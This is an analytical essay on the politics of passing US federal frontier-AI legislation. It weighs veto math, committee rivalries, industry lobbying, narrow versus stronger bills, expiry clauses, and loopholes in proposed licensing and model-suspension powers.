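If all the Democrats in the new Senate agree, they need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks that is probably achievable. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. That would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers this hard at today's level of concern.

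Trump's position is therefore the main obstacle. His administration told Utah's Senate in February that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which closely resembled California's law. He sees the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But his administration has also restricted a model, and he would struggle to call a bill based on the White House Accord an attack on the industry. Getting him to sign a law that takes away his freedom to decide case by case would be much harder.

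Committees are another obstacle. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. The Science Committee approved 11 of the pieces in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined floor vote in December. LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither Obernolte nor Trahan has a leadership post on that committee, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

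Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. This rivalry affects which department would house a regulator. The Kill Switch Act would give its powers to the Department of Homeland Security and went to the committee that oversees that department, while the Energy and Commerce Committee has a bill that would give them to the Commerce Department. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has her own framework for catastrophic risks, as does the Republican leader John Thune with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though they seemed far from a deal in October.

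Companies no longer all lobby for the same thing. The trade group NetChoice attacked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. After safety advocates attacked the preemption language in Anthropic's draft, the company said it would revise that language. On 30 November Amodei outlined a much stronger law that would base evaluators inside companies and let the government block unsafe models. He also suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

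That is a large change in six weeks, and it brings Anthropic closer to the SAFE draft's sponsors, but it doesn't yet commit the company to any bill. The main test of Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions will be whether they lobby for a bill that lets officials stop their products, even when their trade groups oppose it.

### A narrow bill now or a stronger one later

The first argument for a narrow bill is that it could win enough votes to pass. Wiblin thinks some measures could win large majorities in both parties, such as protecting model weights from Chinese theft. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Congress could attach such measures to a budget or defence bill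 that the president can't easily veto.

A narrow law would also give officials time to hire people before they have to use stronger powers. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, its main duties would begin around the end of 2028. Waiting for a president more willing to sign it would delay them until at least 2030.

The main argument for waiting for a stronger bill is that Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after legislating on it. It did not lower its banking threshold even after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Hashim argued similarly against Anthropic's draft, warning that a weak bill could prevent a stronger one while the risks grow. Public concern is also rising, so a bill that looks too strong to pass today may pass after the next serious incident.

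This argument is strongest against a narrow bill that overrides state laws, because states could no longer make up for what Congress left out. A narrow bill without preemption would take away very little, but it would also add little if it only repeated the frameworks and incident reports that the largest developers already owe to states. The most useful narrow bill would do what states can't easily do, such as establishing CAISI in statute and funding it, protecting model weights from foreign governments, and creating an emergency power with clear limits. Congress could pass that in 2027 and keep working on standards and approval.

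### Expiry after three years

The June draft's three-year limit applied to preemption, not to the federal duties. Congress could instead put an end date on a whole AI law, which would probably have very different results.

Temporary laws tend to last when a well-organised industry depends on them. Congress created a three-year federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002 and has kept extending it because insurers and property companies ask for it. The 1994 ban on some semi-automatic rifles had powerful opponents and expired at its ten-year limit in 2004. By the same logic, developers would campaign to renew a freeze on state laws, while temporary duties on them would have fewer defenders. Auditors would defend those duties, but they would have had little time to build a business on the law.

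Three years is also very short for a regulator. If the SAFE draft expired after three years, most of its duties would apply for only 18 months, and developers could wait them out. In the historical data, an agency's risk of being closed rises after its first two or three years, and an expiry date at that point would let opponents close it by doing nothing. A required review after three years, with the law staying in force, would give Congress most of the benefit of an expiry date without that risk.

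Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan that puts the deadline on companies instead, requiring them to get a new charter every ten years. A separate authority funded by their fees would oversee them. Congress itself would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, so the company would lose its right to operate if Congress did nothing. That would make the plan durable in theory, but it also makes the plan very unlikely to pass.

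### Powers that officials could ignore or misuse

A regulator for frontier AI needs the authority to write new rules. Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. The SAFE draft gives CAISI broad powers to set both, but a hostile administration could decline to use them.

The FRONTIER Act's July text is especially weak here. It creates its under secretary in a single line among the definitions. The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, who has no fixed term. The act's only funding is fees to cover the cost of the developers' register. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism.

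The bill's duties vary in how much they depend on that office. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on a fixed date, whatever officials do. But the duty to hire a licensed verifier starts a year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. An administration that never granted a licence could delay the bill's most important check indefinitely. A court might order the office to write overdue rules, but it would be much harder for a court to force the office to approve an applicant. Congress could fix this by setting a date after which the largest developers must hire a verifier, whether or not the verifier is licensed.

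The under secretary can also raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. An administration friendly to developers could therefore release them from the law, but an administration worried about a small, dangerous model could not extend the law to cover it. State attorneys general provide some protection because they can sue over most of the duties, but they first have to opt in under procedures that the under secretary writes.

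MONITOR's approval requirement would keep new models off the market if officials did nothing, unless the law treated silence as approval. Inaction under the FRONTIER Act leaves models on the market. Developers would therefore want the office that approves models to have enough staff, though they would care less about whether those staff were careful. An administration could still approve its friends' models quickly and delay a critic's.

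The dispute over Fable 5 was a concrete example of that danger, which the FRONTIER Act would address by setting a procedure for suspending models. The commerce secretary could suspend a model immediately if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give reasons and offer the company a chance to fix the problem. The first order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other route.

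These limits improve on a letter under the export regulations, but they leave two gaps. Officials could give a different reason, such as foreign espionage, and go back to export controls. And apart from some constitutional claims, courts could not review a first order until the secretary issued a final one. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have been imposed and lifted before any judge considered whether the evidence justified them. Letting a company ask a court for a quick ruling within the first week, with the order in force until then, would close the second gap without slowing the government in an emergency.
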